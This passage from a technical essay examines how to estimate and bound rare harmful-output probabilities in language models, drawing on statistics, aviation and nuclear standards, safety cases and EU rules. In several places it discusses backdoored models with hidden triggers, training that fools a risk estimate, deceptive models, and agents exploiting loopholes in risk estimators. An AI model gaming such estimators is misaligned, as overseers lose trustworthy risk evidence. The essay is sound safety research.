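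Their procedure for choosing the settings can't find a missed kind of failure either, because it scores each candidate only on harmful answers that the steered copies have already produced. This may not matter much for plain refusals, since a copy that refuses less often probably gives much the same answers as the original does when it fails to refuse. There is less reason to expect this similarity in a model with a hidden trigger, whose harmful outputs may have nothing to do with refusing. The paper gives average errors against the ordinary samples but no upper limit for an individual estimate.

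### Markov chains on whole completions

Dorman and colleagues, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do not need a separate unsafe model. They study TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters that writes children's stories, and ask how often its continuations of a fixed opening have extreme scores. One score is a readability index based on word and sentence length. A high value means difficult text, which counts as unwanted behaviour in a model for small children.

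Their method multiplies the probability of each completion by an exponential of its score, a technique Cramér took from Esscher. To sample from the resulting distribution, they start with a 100-token completion, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite everything after the cut. They always keep the new version if its score moves in the desired direction, and sometimes keep it if it doesn't. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a sequence in which each completion depends only on the one before. Some chains pass through ten levels that give increasing weight to high scores, and others do the same for low scores. A reweighting formula then combines the samples from all the levels with 200,000 ordinary completions to recover the original distribution.

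The chains generated about 400 million tokens for each score. Ordinary sampling with a similar number of tokens gave 4.1 million completions, very few of them in the tails. The chains reached densities several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary sampling did, and the distributions were strongly non-Gaussian.

Dorman and colleagues analyze error more thoroughly than most work on this problem does. They discard the first tenth of each chain, compare parallel chains, and drop any level of pressure at which the chains disagree too much. To get a 96% interval, they resample whole chains 100 times and recompute the estimate each time. They also compare the final results with those from only the first half of each chain. In parts of the tail, the change was nearly as large as the estimate. They conclude that the tail values may still shift substantially but are probably of the right order of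 magnitude.

Unlike the steered sampler, this method gives intervals with an upper end. Dorman and colleagues warn, however, that readers should be careful about treating these intervals as containing the truth 96% of the time. The estimates approach the truth as the chains get longer, but they can be biased at any fixed length. The checks also only compare chains with each other, so if every chain misses the same group of completions, the chains will agree and the interval will be narrow and too low.

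Chains often got trapped in repetitive text when they were under strong pressure towards high readability scores. One completion repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times. Dorman and colleagues suggest letting chains under different levels of pressure swap completions, which should help the trapped ones escape.

The method is also difficult to apply to safety because a chain needs a score that can rise gradually, so it can't work directly with a yes-or-no label such as "harmful". Dorman and colleagues propose using a substitute, such as a count of words that suggest unsafe text. The chains would explore completions with many of these words and could easily miss a harmful answer written in polite, technical language.

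### Choosing the model with the lowest estimate

Suppose a developer gets an unbiased estimate of the risk of each of several candidate models and releases the one with the lowest estimate. That estimate will be too low on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect with the sign reversed, where people pick the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed.

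The proof is short. Let model $i$ have true risk $p_i$ and unbiased estimate $\hat p_i$, and let $s$ be the model with the lowest estimate. Then $\hat p_s \le \hat p_i$ for every $i$. Taking averages gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat p_s] \le p_i$ for every $i$, including the safest model. And the selected model can't be safer than the safest one. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p_s] \;\le\; \min_i p_i \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[p_s].$$

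The average estimate is too low if there is any chance that the developer selects a model other than the safest. The proof doesn't require the estimates to be independent.

For example, suppose model A has a risk of $10^{-6}$ and its estimate is always exact. Model B has a risk of $10^{-5}$, and its estimate is noisy but unbiased: it is zero nine times out of ten and $10^{-4}$ otherwise. Because of this noise, a developer who chooses the model with the lower estimate picks B 90% of the time, although B is ten times as dangerous. Over many such choices, the estimated risk of the chosen model averages $10^{-7}$, while its true risk averages $9.1 \times 10^{-6}$, which is 91 times higher.

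Estimates with symmetric errors have the same problem. Smith and Winkler consider three options with equal true values and normally distributed errors. The best-looking of the three is, on average, 0.85 standard deviations better on paper than in reality. Their original figures for options with different true values came from a faulty simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published corrected ones, which show a larger effect. We can apply these to three models if we measure risk in orders of magnitude and assume that the typical error is one order of magnitude:

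| Gap between one model's risk and the next | Chance of choosing the safest model | Average shortfall of the chosen estimate | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.85 orders of magnitude | 7 |
| 10 times | 73% | 0.54 | 3.5 |
| 100 times | 92% | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 0.07 | 1.2 |

The effect grows with the number of candidates. According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, it reaches about two standard deviations for 30 equal options, which here would make the chosen estimate about a hundred times too low.

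*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) points out that ordinary confidence intervals also become unreliable under this kind of selection. Suppose 20 equally risky models each get an independent upper bound that is too low 5% of the time. If the developer picks the model with the lowest bound, that bound is wrong whenever any of the 20 is wrong, which happens 64% of the time. A simple fix is to use bounds that each fail only 0.25% of the time. By the union bound, the chance that any of the 20 fails is then at most 5%.

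Another remedy is to estimate the chosen model's risk again with fresh samples. Angell and colleagues did something similar to check for overestimates. For each request, they had another language model write 25 rewordings and picked the one with the highest estimated risk, a choice that tends to make the estimate too high. They then drew new ordinary answers to the selected rewordings, and the results were in line with the estimates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 100 rose from 11% to 61%.

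Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts with a prior distribution for how risky such models usually are and moves each estimate towards it, moving noisier estimates further. Suppose the prior is centred on $10^{-6}$, and both the prior and the estimates' errors have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. An estimate of $10^{-8}$ then becomes $10^{-7}$. If the prior is right, selecting among the adjusted estimates adds no bias, because each is already the best guess given all the data that led to the choice. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that a paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst can learn the prior from many similar cases. For catastrophic risks, there is no collection of similar models with known probabilities to learn it from.

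### Training a model to lower its estimate

Training is a far more intensive form of selection. ARC discusses a scheme that trains a model to lower its probability of catastrophe while searching for input distributions that raise it. Since calculating the true probability would take too much computation, training would have to rely on an estimate. Training can lower that estimate by making the model safer or by moving to parameters where the estimate is too low.

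Suppose a developer chooses among 1,000 equally risky versions of a model, and the risk estimates have independent errors of about one order of magnitude. The lowest estimate will typically be more than 1,000 times too low. This number is only illustrative, because gradient descent doesn't pick from a list like this and similar versions probably have similar errors.

Drawing fresh samples at each training step would prevent the model from exploiting chance errors in one particular sample, but it would not help if the steered copy never produces a certain kind of harmful answer. A training step that moves the model's failures into that category would then lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

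ARC considers an extreme case, in which a training algorithm tries random parameter settings until it finds an unlucky one, whose true average output is much higher than its structure would suggest. ARC proposes building an explanation of the network alongside training. The explanation could then record that the search had picked an unlucky setting, but the estimator would have to use this record without checking it. ARC doesn't expect checking to be feasible, because it could multiply the running time by a factor as large as the description of the network's parameters.

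ARC's accuracy target also allows severe underestimates. An estimator with enough computing time for $n$ runs of the model meets the target if its average squared error is no larger than that of $n$ random samples, which is about $p/n$ for a small probability $p$. An estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below roughly $1/n$. An estimator could therefore meet this target by answering zero for any probability too small for $n$ samples to detect. ARC hopes that a method that matches sampling in the worst case will do far better on trained networks, and low probability estimation depends on that improvement.

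### Unpredictable errors

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different standard. A heuristic estimator is a hypothetical algorithm that takes a mathematical expression $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi$ about it, and returns a best guess $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. The paper's example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. With no further information, the estimate should be 90, or 4.5 per digit. Given a proof that the first digit is 5, it should rise to 90.5. With a proof for every digit, it reaches the true value of 78.

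The standard is that the estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. One version, which Christiano and colleagues call iterated estimation, requires that

$$\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi') \quad \text{whenever } \Pi' \subseteq \Pi.$$

In words, if the estimator has seen only some of the arguments, its guess about what it will estimate after seeing the rest should equal its current estimate. Another version requires the errors to average zero over some distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of expressions:

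$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)\,] = 0.$$

These demands are reasonable for a best guess, but an estimator that meets them will sometimes be too low unless it is exactly right with probability 1. If an estimator is never too low, then $Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ is never positive, and a quantity that is never positive can average zero only if it is zero with probability 1. Any other estimator that is never too low is predictably too high on average, so we could make its estimates more accurate on average by lowering them.

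Suppose one network in a thousand has a catastrophe probability of $10^{-6}$, the others have a probability of zero, and we have no argument that distinguishes them. The correct best guess for each network is then $10^{-9}$. Its average error is zero, but it is a thousand times too low for the one dangerous network. Further arguments about a given network would almost certainly lower the estimate, since 999 in a thousand are harmless. Calling the error unpredictable in this sense means only that the rare large increase and the likely small decrease balance out on average. Here the true probability varies between networks while the estimate stays the same, the reverse of the example at the start of the section.

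Christiano and colleagues do have one requirement about bounds. If the arguments include a proof that $Y$ lies between two numbers, the estimate must lie between them too. But the upper bound then comes from the proof, and a proof that the risk is below one in a thousand still allows an estimate of one in a billion.

The standard is also hard to state precisely. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about its own output as a special case, without estimating any better. Zero average error depends on a choice of distribution that Christiano and colleagues call seemingly arbitrary, and requiring it can conflict with common sense. They combined three reasonable estimates of a matrix's permanent, a number calculated from its entries, so that the average error was zero. The combined estimate was negative for some matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents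 are always positive. They conclude that none of their formal versions of the standard is satisfactory so far.

The optimizer's curse also arises when someone selects which arguments the estimator receives. Christiano and colleagues give the example of an argument that computes all the positive terms in a sum and none of the negative ones. Similarly, a developer who wants a low risk estimate could present every reason a failure is unlikely and leave out the mechanisms that make it more likely. One proposal, surprise accounting, penalises an argument for each computation it includes and so favours short explanations over long, selective ones. This would help people find good arguments, but it would not stop a selective argument from skewing the estimate.

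## Why a safety argument needs an upper bound

Suppose the owners of the engineering assistant will release it only if the probability $p$ of a harmful suggestion is at most some limit $\tau$, say one in a billion per request. Their analysts study the network, multiply some probabilities and arrive at a best guess of one in ten billion. This is below the limit, but there is a simple argument that it does not justify a release:

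1. The owners need to support the claim that $p \le \tau$.
2. Evidence supports this claim only if it counts against values of $p$ above $\tau$.
3. A point estimate with no error limit does not count against any of those values.
4. Releasing a model whose $p$ is above $\tau$ costs far more than shelving one whose $p$ is below it.

C: Therefore, the owners need an upper bound on $p$ that is no higher than $\tau$.

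Premise 3 is not too strong, because even a sensible method's estimate is only worth as much as our knowledge of the method's errors allows. If a method had been tried on many comparable models and had never been more than 100 times too low, an estimate of $10^{-12}$ would be decent evidence that $p$ is below $10^{-10}$. The track record would serve as an error limit, making $10^{-10}$ an informal upper bound. The methods in the token benchmark have no such record, even on harmless tokens in small models.

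Premise 4 determines how sure the owners have to be. Let shelving a safe model cost 1 unit and releasing an unsafe one cost $L$ units. If $c$ is their credence that $p$ exceeds the limit, releasing has the lower expected cost only when $cL < 1-c$, which means

$$c < \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

If the two mistakes were equally bad, the owners would only need to think $p$ was more likely than not to be below the limit, and a median estimate just under the limit would almost be enough. If the unsafe release is 999 times worse, they must be 99.9% sure that $p$ is below the limit. Nobody knows the right value of this ratio, $L$, for a doomsday device, but it is surely much larger than 1.

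### From one request to a whole deployment

A limit per request makes sense only in light of how many requests the model will receive. If each of $N$ requests has a probability of harm of at most $B$, the union bound gives

$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful output}) \le NB.$$

The same product limits the expected number of harmful outputs, even if failures come in clusters. This assumes that users' requests follow the distribution for which the bound holds.

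In aviation, a small failure probability adds up quickly over many hours of operation or many inputs. One requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. They do not find the requirement unreasonable, since the system is one of many on each aircraft. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive a limit per input from the limit for a whole flight. If flight software is allowed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over ten hours and processes ten inputs per second, it handles 360,000 inputs, so the limit per input is $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$.

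For a chatbot that receives 2.5 billion messages a day, keeping the chance of even one harmful output in a year below 1% would require an upper bound of about $10^{-14}$ on the probability of a harmful output per message.

The multiplication also carries over any error in the estimate. A best guess of $10^{-12}$ implies a 0.1% chance of harm over a billion requests. If the true probability is a thousand times higher and requests fail independently, the chance is 63%.

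### What clean tests can show

Random testing supplies an upper bound without any theory of how the network works. Since $n$ random inputs all come back clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, a clean run lets us reject every value of $p$ for which that chance is below 5%. The largest value that survives satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

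Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is an upper confidence bound: a clean run yields a bound that is too low only if the true $p$ is above $3/n$, and in that case a clean run happens less than 5% of the time. (If the tester sees one failure, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two failures it is about $6.3/n$.)

| Claim | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
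| At most one failure in 1,000 requests on average | 3,000 |
| At most one in a million | 3 million |
| At most one in a billion | 3 billion |
| At most a 1% chance of any failure in a year, at 2.5 billion requests a day | 270 trillion |

The last row follows a general rule. To show that a deployment of $N$ requests has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of any failure, the developer must show that $p \le \varepsilon/N$, which takes $3N/\varepsilon$ clean trials. For a 1% limit, that is 300 clean trials for every request in the deployment.

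Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They assume that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate and that the observer starts with a particular form of complete ignorance about it. After a time $t_0$ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

So after 1,000 hours without failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting another billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure. For a 99% chance of surviving a deployment, the failure-free test must last 99 times as long as the deployment.

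An observer with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but then the conclusion rests mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand. This person has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts. A developer's good record doesn't justify such a strong belief. If the developer's last $n$ systems all turned out to be highly reliable and we knew nothing else, the expected chance that the next one is too would be $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is about 92% for ten systems.

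Fixing a failure makes safety harder to demonstrate, because the repair may introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not. The same is true of retraining a language model after a red team finds a jailbreak. Repeated repairs to software also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that appear most often are removed first. Littlewood and Strigini analyse one command and control system as an example. After 40 failures, its total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the estimate.

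For aircraft software, the required testing time is impractically long. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for a system that meets the ten-hour requirement, testing one copy would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies would take 114 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, with the caveat that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

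Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once and needn't wait for a real flight. Three billion messages is only slightly more than a day of ChatGPT's traffic. Butler and Finelli allow for testing that runs faster than real use. In their example, a system that receives one input per month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. But users of a popular chatbot already send so many messages that a test set 300 times larger would be enormously expensive to run, even before anyone checks the answers for harm.

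### The 95/95 standard for nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineering has a working standard that uses an upper bound, even though a best guess would be easier to get. When a reactor loses its coolant, the metal cladding around the fuel heats up, and US rules limit its peak temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). Engineers can't cause real accidents to test this, so they simulate them. The simulation depends on many uncertain inputs, such as the reactor's power and how fast heat escapes.

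A single run with the most likely inputs gives only a best guess for the peak temperature. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually expects the operator to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the possible outcomes stay within the limit, a practice known as 95/95.

One accepted way to do this takes 59 runs. For each run, the engineers draw all the uncertain inputs at random. They then take the highest of the 59 peak temperatures and compare it with the limit. Let $T$ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs stay below. The chance that all 59 runs stay below $T$ is

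$$0.95^{59} = 0.0485.$$

So we can be at least 95% confident that the highest run is at or above $T$. With 58 runs, the chance that every run falls below $T$ would be 5.1%, just over the 5% allowed. The calculation doesn't assume a Gaussian or any other distribution of temperatures, so it avoids the problem of a badly fitted tail.

This is the rule of three again, since $3/59$ is about 5%. The standard is workable because it tolerates one outcome in 20 above the limit, though only within an accident that is itself very unlikely. A developer who wanted the same kind of assurance for one outcome in a billion would need three billion runs. The bound also depends on the accuracy of the simulation, and errors in the simulation may affect all 59 runs equally.

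### The chance that the argument is wrong

Any upper bound holds only if its assumptions do. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion really gives the probability on condition that the report's argument is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$\Pr(X) = \Pr(X \mid A)\Pr(A) + \Pr(X \mid \text{not } A)\Pr(\text{not } A).$$

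In their example, the argument looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. They also assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Multiplying the two gives one in a million for the second term, which makes the overall probability a thousand times higher than the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be a mistake in the report.

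The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, although lives depend on them. A widely used Java search routine contained a bug for nine years that appeared only on very large lists. The bug in the QLD code and Smith and Winkler's faulty simulation are examples closer to this report's subject.

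Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the background theory, the model of the particular problem, and the calculation. The model is the weakest part of a Gaussian extrapolation, because we have good reason to doubt that the bell curve holds six standard deviations out, and careful arithmetic doesn't remove that doubt. Mathematical proof greatly reduces the chance of a miscalculation, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its environment, which may not match the real ones. They add that if a proof turns out to be wrong, we learn nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very high or very low.

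The effect is largest for the smallest numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking in Oxford put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$. An independence assumption also gave $10^{-40}$ for the 20 features in ARC's example. Both numbers are far smaller than any plausible chance of an error in the reasoning behind them, so neither is a credible degree of belief, even if the calculation is correct.

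Ord and colleagues argue that a mistake is generally as likely to make an estimate too high as too low, but that a mistake in an extremely low estimate has probably made it too low, because almost any other value would be higher. This problem doesn't make all arguments useless, since a second argument that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses may hold even if the first fails. Two independent arguments that each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw have a one-in-a-million chance of both being flawed. But if half of the flaws in one argument would also affect the other, the chance is one in 2,000, so wrongly assuming independence can cause a large error here too.

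### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish between a probability inside a claim and confidence in the claim. If a forecaster says it will be sunny all day, and such forecasts are right 19 times out of 20, we can be 95% confident in the
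claim. Likewise, a developer may claim that the chance of serious harm is below one in a thousand, and a regulator may be 90% confident that this claim is true.

The developer can trade the strength of a claim against the confidence placed in it. The claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all is very strong, and the evidence for it will usually be weak. A claim that limits the probability of damage above a certain size is weaker but may deserve more confidence. A point estimate of that probability does not include a confidence level.

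Barrett and colleagues examine a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks to see how much confidence a real argument could justify. The claim is that the developer will detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. To do so, the developer must spot the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five more and shut the model down within another one. Each of these three steps needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence applies, which makes six components. The seventh is the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay.

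They combine the components in two ways. One multiplies the probabilities that each is true. The other adds up the doubts:

$$\Pr(\text{claim}) \ge 1 - \sum_{i}\,(1-q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that component $i$ holds. With illustrative probabilities such as 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three steps, multiplication gives an overall confidence of about 20%. Adding the doubts gives a negative number, which they round up to zero. (They list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but adding the doubts doesn't require it, because this is the union bound applied to the ways in which the argument could fail.)

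For 95% confidence in the whole claim, each of the seven components would need about 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to achieve, and the seven components are only a fragment of a full case. For 99.9% confidence in the whole claim, each component would need 99.986%. It is hard to imagine evidence that would justify either level of confidence in a claim such as "the company will follow its emergency protocol under pressure."

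Engineers who work with safety cases are sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative confidence methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method Barrett and colleagues use, recommend its results mainly for comparing arguments and finding weak points. That seems sensible, but it also means that current safety cases can't supply the confidence that a bound of one in a billion would need, even if somebody had calculated the bound correctly.

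### Safety margins in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary tool that developers can use to comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to describe and justify their criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, including a set of risk tiers. They must then apply these criteria and decide whether to proceed with the model. The chapter also invokes the precautionary principle, particularly for risks where the available scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

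According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the developer must work out before a release how far its safeguards reduce each risk, then include a safety margin. The margin must account for past gaps and limitations in model evaluations, and for the possibility that someone gets around the safeguards. The developer then compares the result with its criteria.

A margin of this kind makes a risk estimate more cautious, as an upper bound would, but whether it amounts to an upper bound depends on how its size is chosen. Suppose a developer estimates a risk at $10^{-8}$ and adds a tenfold margin because ten is a round number. On the token benchmark, that margin would not have covered the worst underestimates of either QLD or GA-AMLS. If the developer instead based the margin on the measured errors of its own past estimates, it would have the kind of error limit premise 3 requires. The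 requirement to consider past evaluations is a step towards this, but developers write their own acceptance criteria, so two developers could apply very different standards to the same evidence.

### Whether the average is enough

An economist might reject the argument's first premise because rational decisions depend on expected costs and benefits, which require only the average of $p$ over everything the decision-maker thinks possible. Risk is commonly defined as an expected value. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, define AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm, which is the sum of each outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. If a failure does a fixed amount of damage, the expected damage per request is that amount times the average of $p$, and calculating it requires no upper bound.

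This objection is partly right, but it does not help anyone who relies on a best guess. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that $p$ is $10^{-9}$ and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is $10^{-4}$, perhaps because the model may contain a trigger that nobody has found. The average is

$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-4} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

This average is a thousand times higher than the best guess, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analyst considers unlikely. To calculate the average, we have to know how probable the high values are, which a point estimate leaves out.

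The example also exposes a weakness in 95% bounds. The analyst is more than 95% sure that $p$ does not exceed $10^{-9}$, so $10^{-9}$ is a perfectly valid upper bound at that level, and the average is still a thousand times higher. In general, if $p$ is at most $B$ with probability $1-\delta$, and at most $M$ even when that bound fails, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p] \le B + \delta M.$$

With 95% credence and nothing known about $M$, which could be as large as 1, this only guarantees an average below about 5%. So besides a small $B$, a safety argument needs either a very small $\delta$ or a separate reason to think that a failure of the bound would not be disastrous.

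Lowering the statistical part of $\delta$ takes relatively little extra testing. A clean run of $n$ trials gives a bound of $\ln(1/\delta)/n$, so for the same bound, going from a 5% to a one-in-a-million chance of error takes only 4.6 times as many trials. (Strictly, a confidence level isn't a credence, but Littlewood and Strigini find that the two approaches generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the observer has very strong prior beliefs.) More trials cannot reduce the chance that the detector misses a kind of harm or that the test inputs are unrepresentative. For very small limits, those possibilities will usually account for most of the average.

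### When caution makes a bound useless

A more practical complaint is that cautious assumptions compound. Suppose the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and the calculation has five steps. If the analysts deliberately overestimate by a factor of ten at each step, they report $10^{-4}$. The bound is correct, but it would block a model that easily meets a limit of one in a million. Adding up the doubts about each part of a safety case has a similar effect. Barrett and colleagues point out that a more thorough case has more parts, so it may end up with lower confidence than a sloppy one.

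Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose an upper bound on the probability of harm. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The average of the members' estimates of that probability may be much lower than the correct member's estimate. The highest estimate is an upper bound because the correct member's estimate can't exceed it.

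The method drops theories that the data have made implausible, to keep absurd theories from setting the bound. It ranks the theories by their probability given the data and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Let $w$ be the true theory's prior probability. If $\alpha < \delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory is never dropped, and the highest estimate among the remaining theories is a valid upper bound at every step. This holds even if the observations aren't independent.

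The bound holds only if the true theory is on the list with a positive prior probability, and choosing $\alpha$ requires knowing how small that probability might be. The system also has to calculate the probabilities of all the theories, which is infeasible for any rich description of the world, so a neural network would have to approximate them. Bengio and colleagues list the network's errors as an open problem, along with the danger that an AI agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

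They tested the idea on a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten actions and dies if its reward is too high. A hidden vector of ten zeros and ones determines the average rewards, so there are 1,024 possibilities, all equally likely at the start. For $\delta = 5\%$, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. At first, the agent can't rule out any possibility, so it has to act as if the most dangerous of the 1,024 were true.

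With a very small $\alpha$, the safeguard prevented most deaths, but it rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely intervened and the agent often died. At that setting, it usually reported a harm probability below 50% for actions where the true probability was 50%. Intermediate values of $\alpha$ worked about as well as averaging over the possibilities. In this game, the settings with a real guarantee were too cautious to be of much use.

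Nuclear regulation suggests a partial remedy. US rules originally required pessimistic assumptions at many points in the accident simulation. In 1988, the regulator began allowing realistic simulations if the operator accounted for the uncertainty in the final result. The 59 runs account for it by varying all the inputs together, so the bound reflects how likely the inputs are to be unfavourable at the same time. An AI developer could do the same with the uncertain steps in a risk calculation, but it would need some idea of how large the errors are and whether they tend to occur together. Treating the errors as independent could bring back the original problem.

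Requiring an upper bound need not rule out every system. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends the principle that very high stakes lower the bar for taking a risk seriously, and considers the objection that this would prohibit almost anything if someone claims a large enough disaster. It answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a fair reply for AI development as a whole, but it doesn't settle what the owners of the engineering assistant should do about a risk of one in a billion. They still have to pick a limit they would accept, as the aviation industry does without grounding every aircraft. If the best available bound is far above that limit, the owners have learned that their evidence is weak, which is worth knowing even if the model is safe.

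### Estimates for detection and for training

The Alignment Research Center has less demanding uses in mind for probability estimates than certifying an upper bound. It accepts that accurate estimates are computationally infeasible in general, but hopes that rough ones will be enough to tell a deceptive model from a benign one, since the probabilities for the two should be very far apart.

Suppose the deceptive model's probability is at least $10^{-12}$ and the benign model's is at most $10^{-30}$. If we treat any estimate above $10^{-20}$ as a warning, we can underestimate the deceptive model's probability by a factor of almost $10^8$ and still get the warning. Certifying a limit of one in a billion leaves much less room for error, since a tenfold underestimate may be too much.

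But we still need some limit on the error. In ARC's example of 20 features, a single rare kind of request could make the independence estimate $10^{31}$ times too low, which would put the estimate for the deceptive model well below the threshold. The size of the gap is also a conjecture, since nobody has measured it for a real deceptive model. A high estimate would be a good reason to investigate a model further. A low estimate would clear the model only if we knew that the method could not underestimate the risk from a deliberate plan by more than the gap.

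Matolcsi makes a related distinction between a probability that a developer cites in a safety case and a number that training is meant to reduce. The second use doesn't require a claim that $p$ is below any particular limit. If every estimate were exactly a thousand times too low, a search for risky input distributions would still find the same ones, and training would still move the model in the right direction.

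Matolcsi considers this use promising, even with much simpler tools than the ones ARC hopes to build. But it requires the estimate to rise and fall with the true risk, and Matolcsi doubts that any method will be reliable enough. For example, suppose we give ChatGPT ten random words from the dictionary and want to estimate the probability that it writes at least a hundred words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A conversation could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that it is hard to see how anyone would add up their probabilities.

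The two uses also conflict, because a low estimate is weaker evidence of safety once training has pushed it down. The safety case then needs a bound that was not used in training. Running $n$ new trials without a failure can supply one, but no lower than about $3/n$.

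## Chernoff bounds and related inequalities

If we know certain averages of the quantity that triggers harm, we can use them to get a small upper bound on its tail probability without testing a billion inputs. We can try this on the earlier Poisson count of active features, which has mean 10. The count reaches 30 with probability $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, about 700 times the probability under a fitted Gaussian.

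### From Markov's inequality to the Chernoff bound

Let $Z$ be a quantity that is never negative, and let $a$ be a positive threshold. Take a variable that equals 1 when $Z \ge a$ and 0 otherwise. It never exceeds $Z/a$, so its average can't exceed the average of $Z/a$. This is Markov's inequality:

$$\Pr(Z \ge a) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[Z]}{a}.$$

For the Poisson count, Markov's inequality gives $10/30$, or 0.33. That is over a million times the true probability, but no bound that uses only the mean can be lower, because a count that is 30 on a third of inputs and 0 on the rest also has mean 10.

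Cantelli's inequality adds the variance $\sigma^2$. Suppose we want the probability that $X$ lies at least $s$ above its mean $\mu$. For any $u \ge 0$, this event implies $(X-\mu+u)^2 \ge (s+u)^2$, and a square is never negative, so Markov's inequality applies:

$$\Pr(X-\mu \ge s) \le \frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(s+u)^2}.$$

The right side is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/s$, which gives

$$\Pr(X - \mu \ge s) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

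The count has variance 10 and the threshold is 20 above the mean, so Cantelli's inequality gives a bound of $10/410 = 0.024$. A variable that equals 30 with probability $1/41$ and 9.5 otherwise attains this bound. It isn't a whole-number count, but the inequality doesn't assume one. The bound falls only with the square of the distance from the mean, so to certify a tail probability of one in a billion, the threshold would have to be about 31,600 standard deviations above the mean.

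The Chernoff bound applies Markov's inequality to an exponential. For any rate $h > 0$, $X \ge a$ exactly when $e^{hX} \ge e^{ha}$, so

$$\Pr(X \ge a) \le e^{-ha}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{hX}].$$

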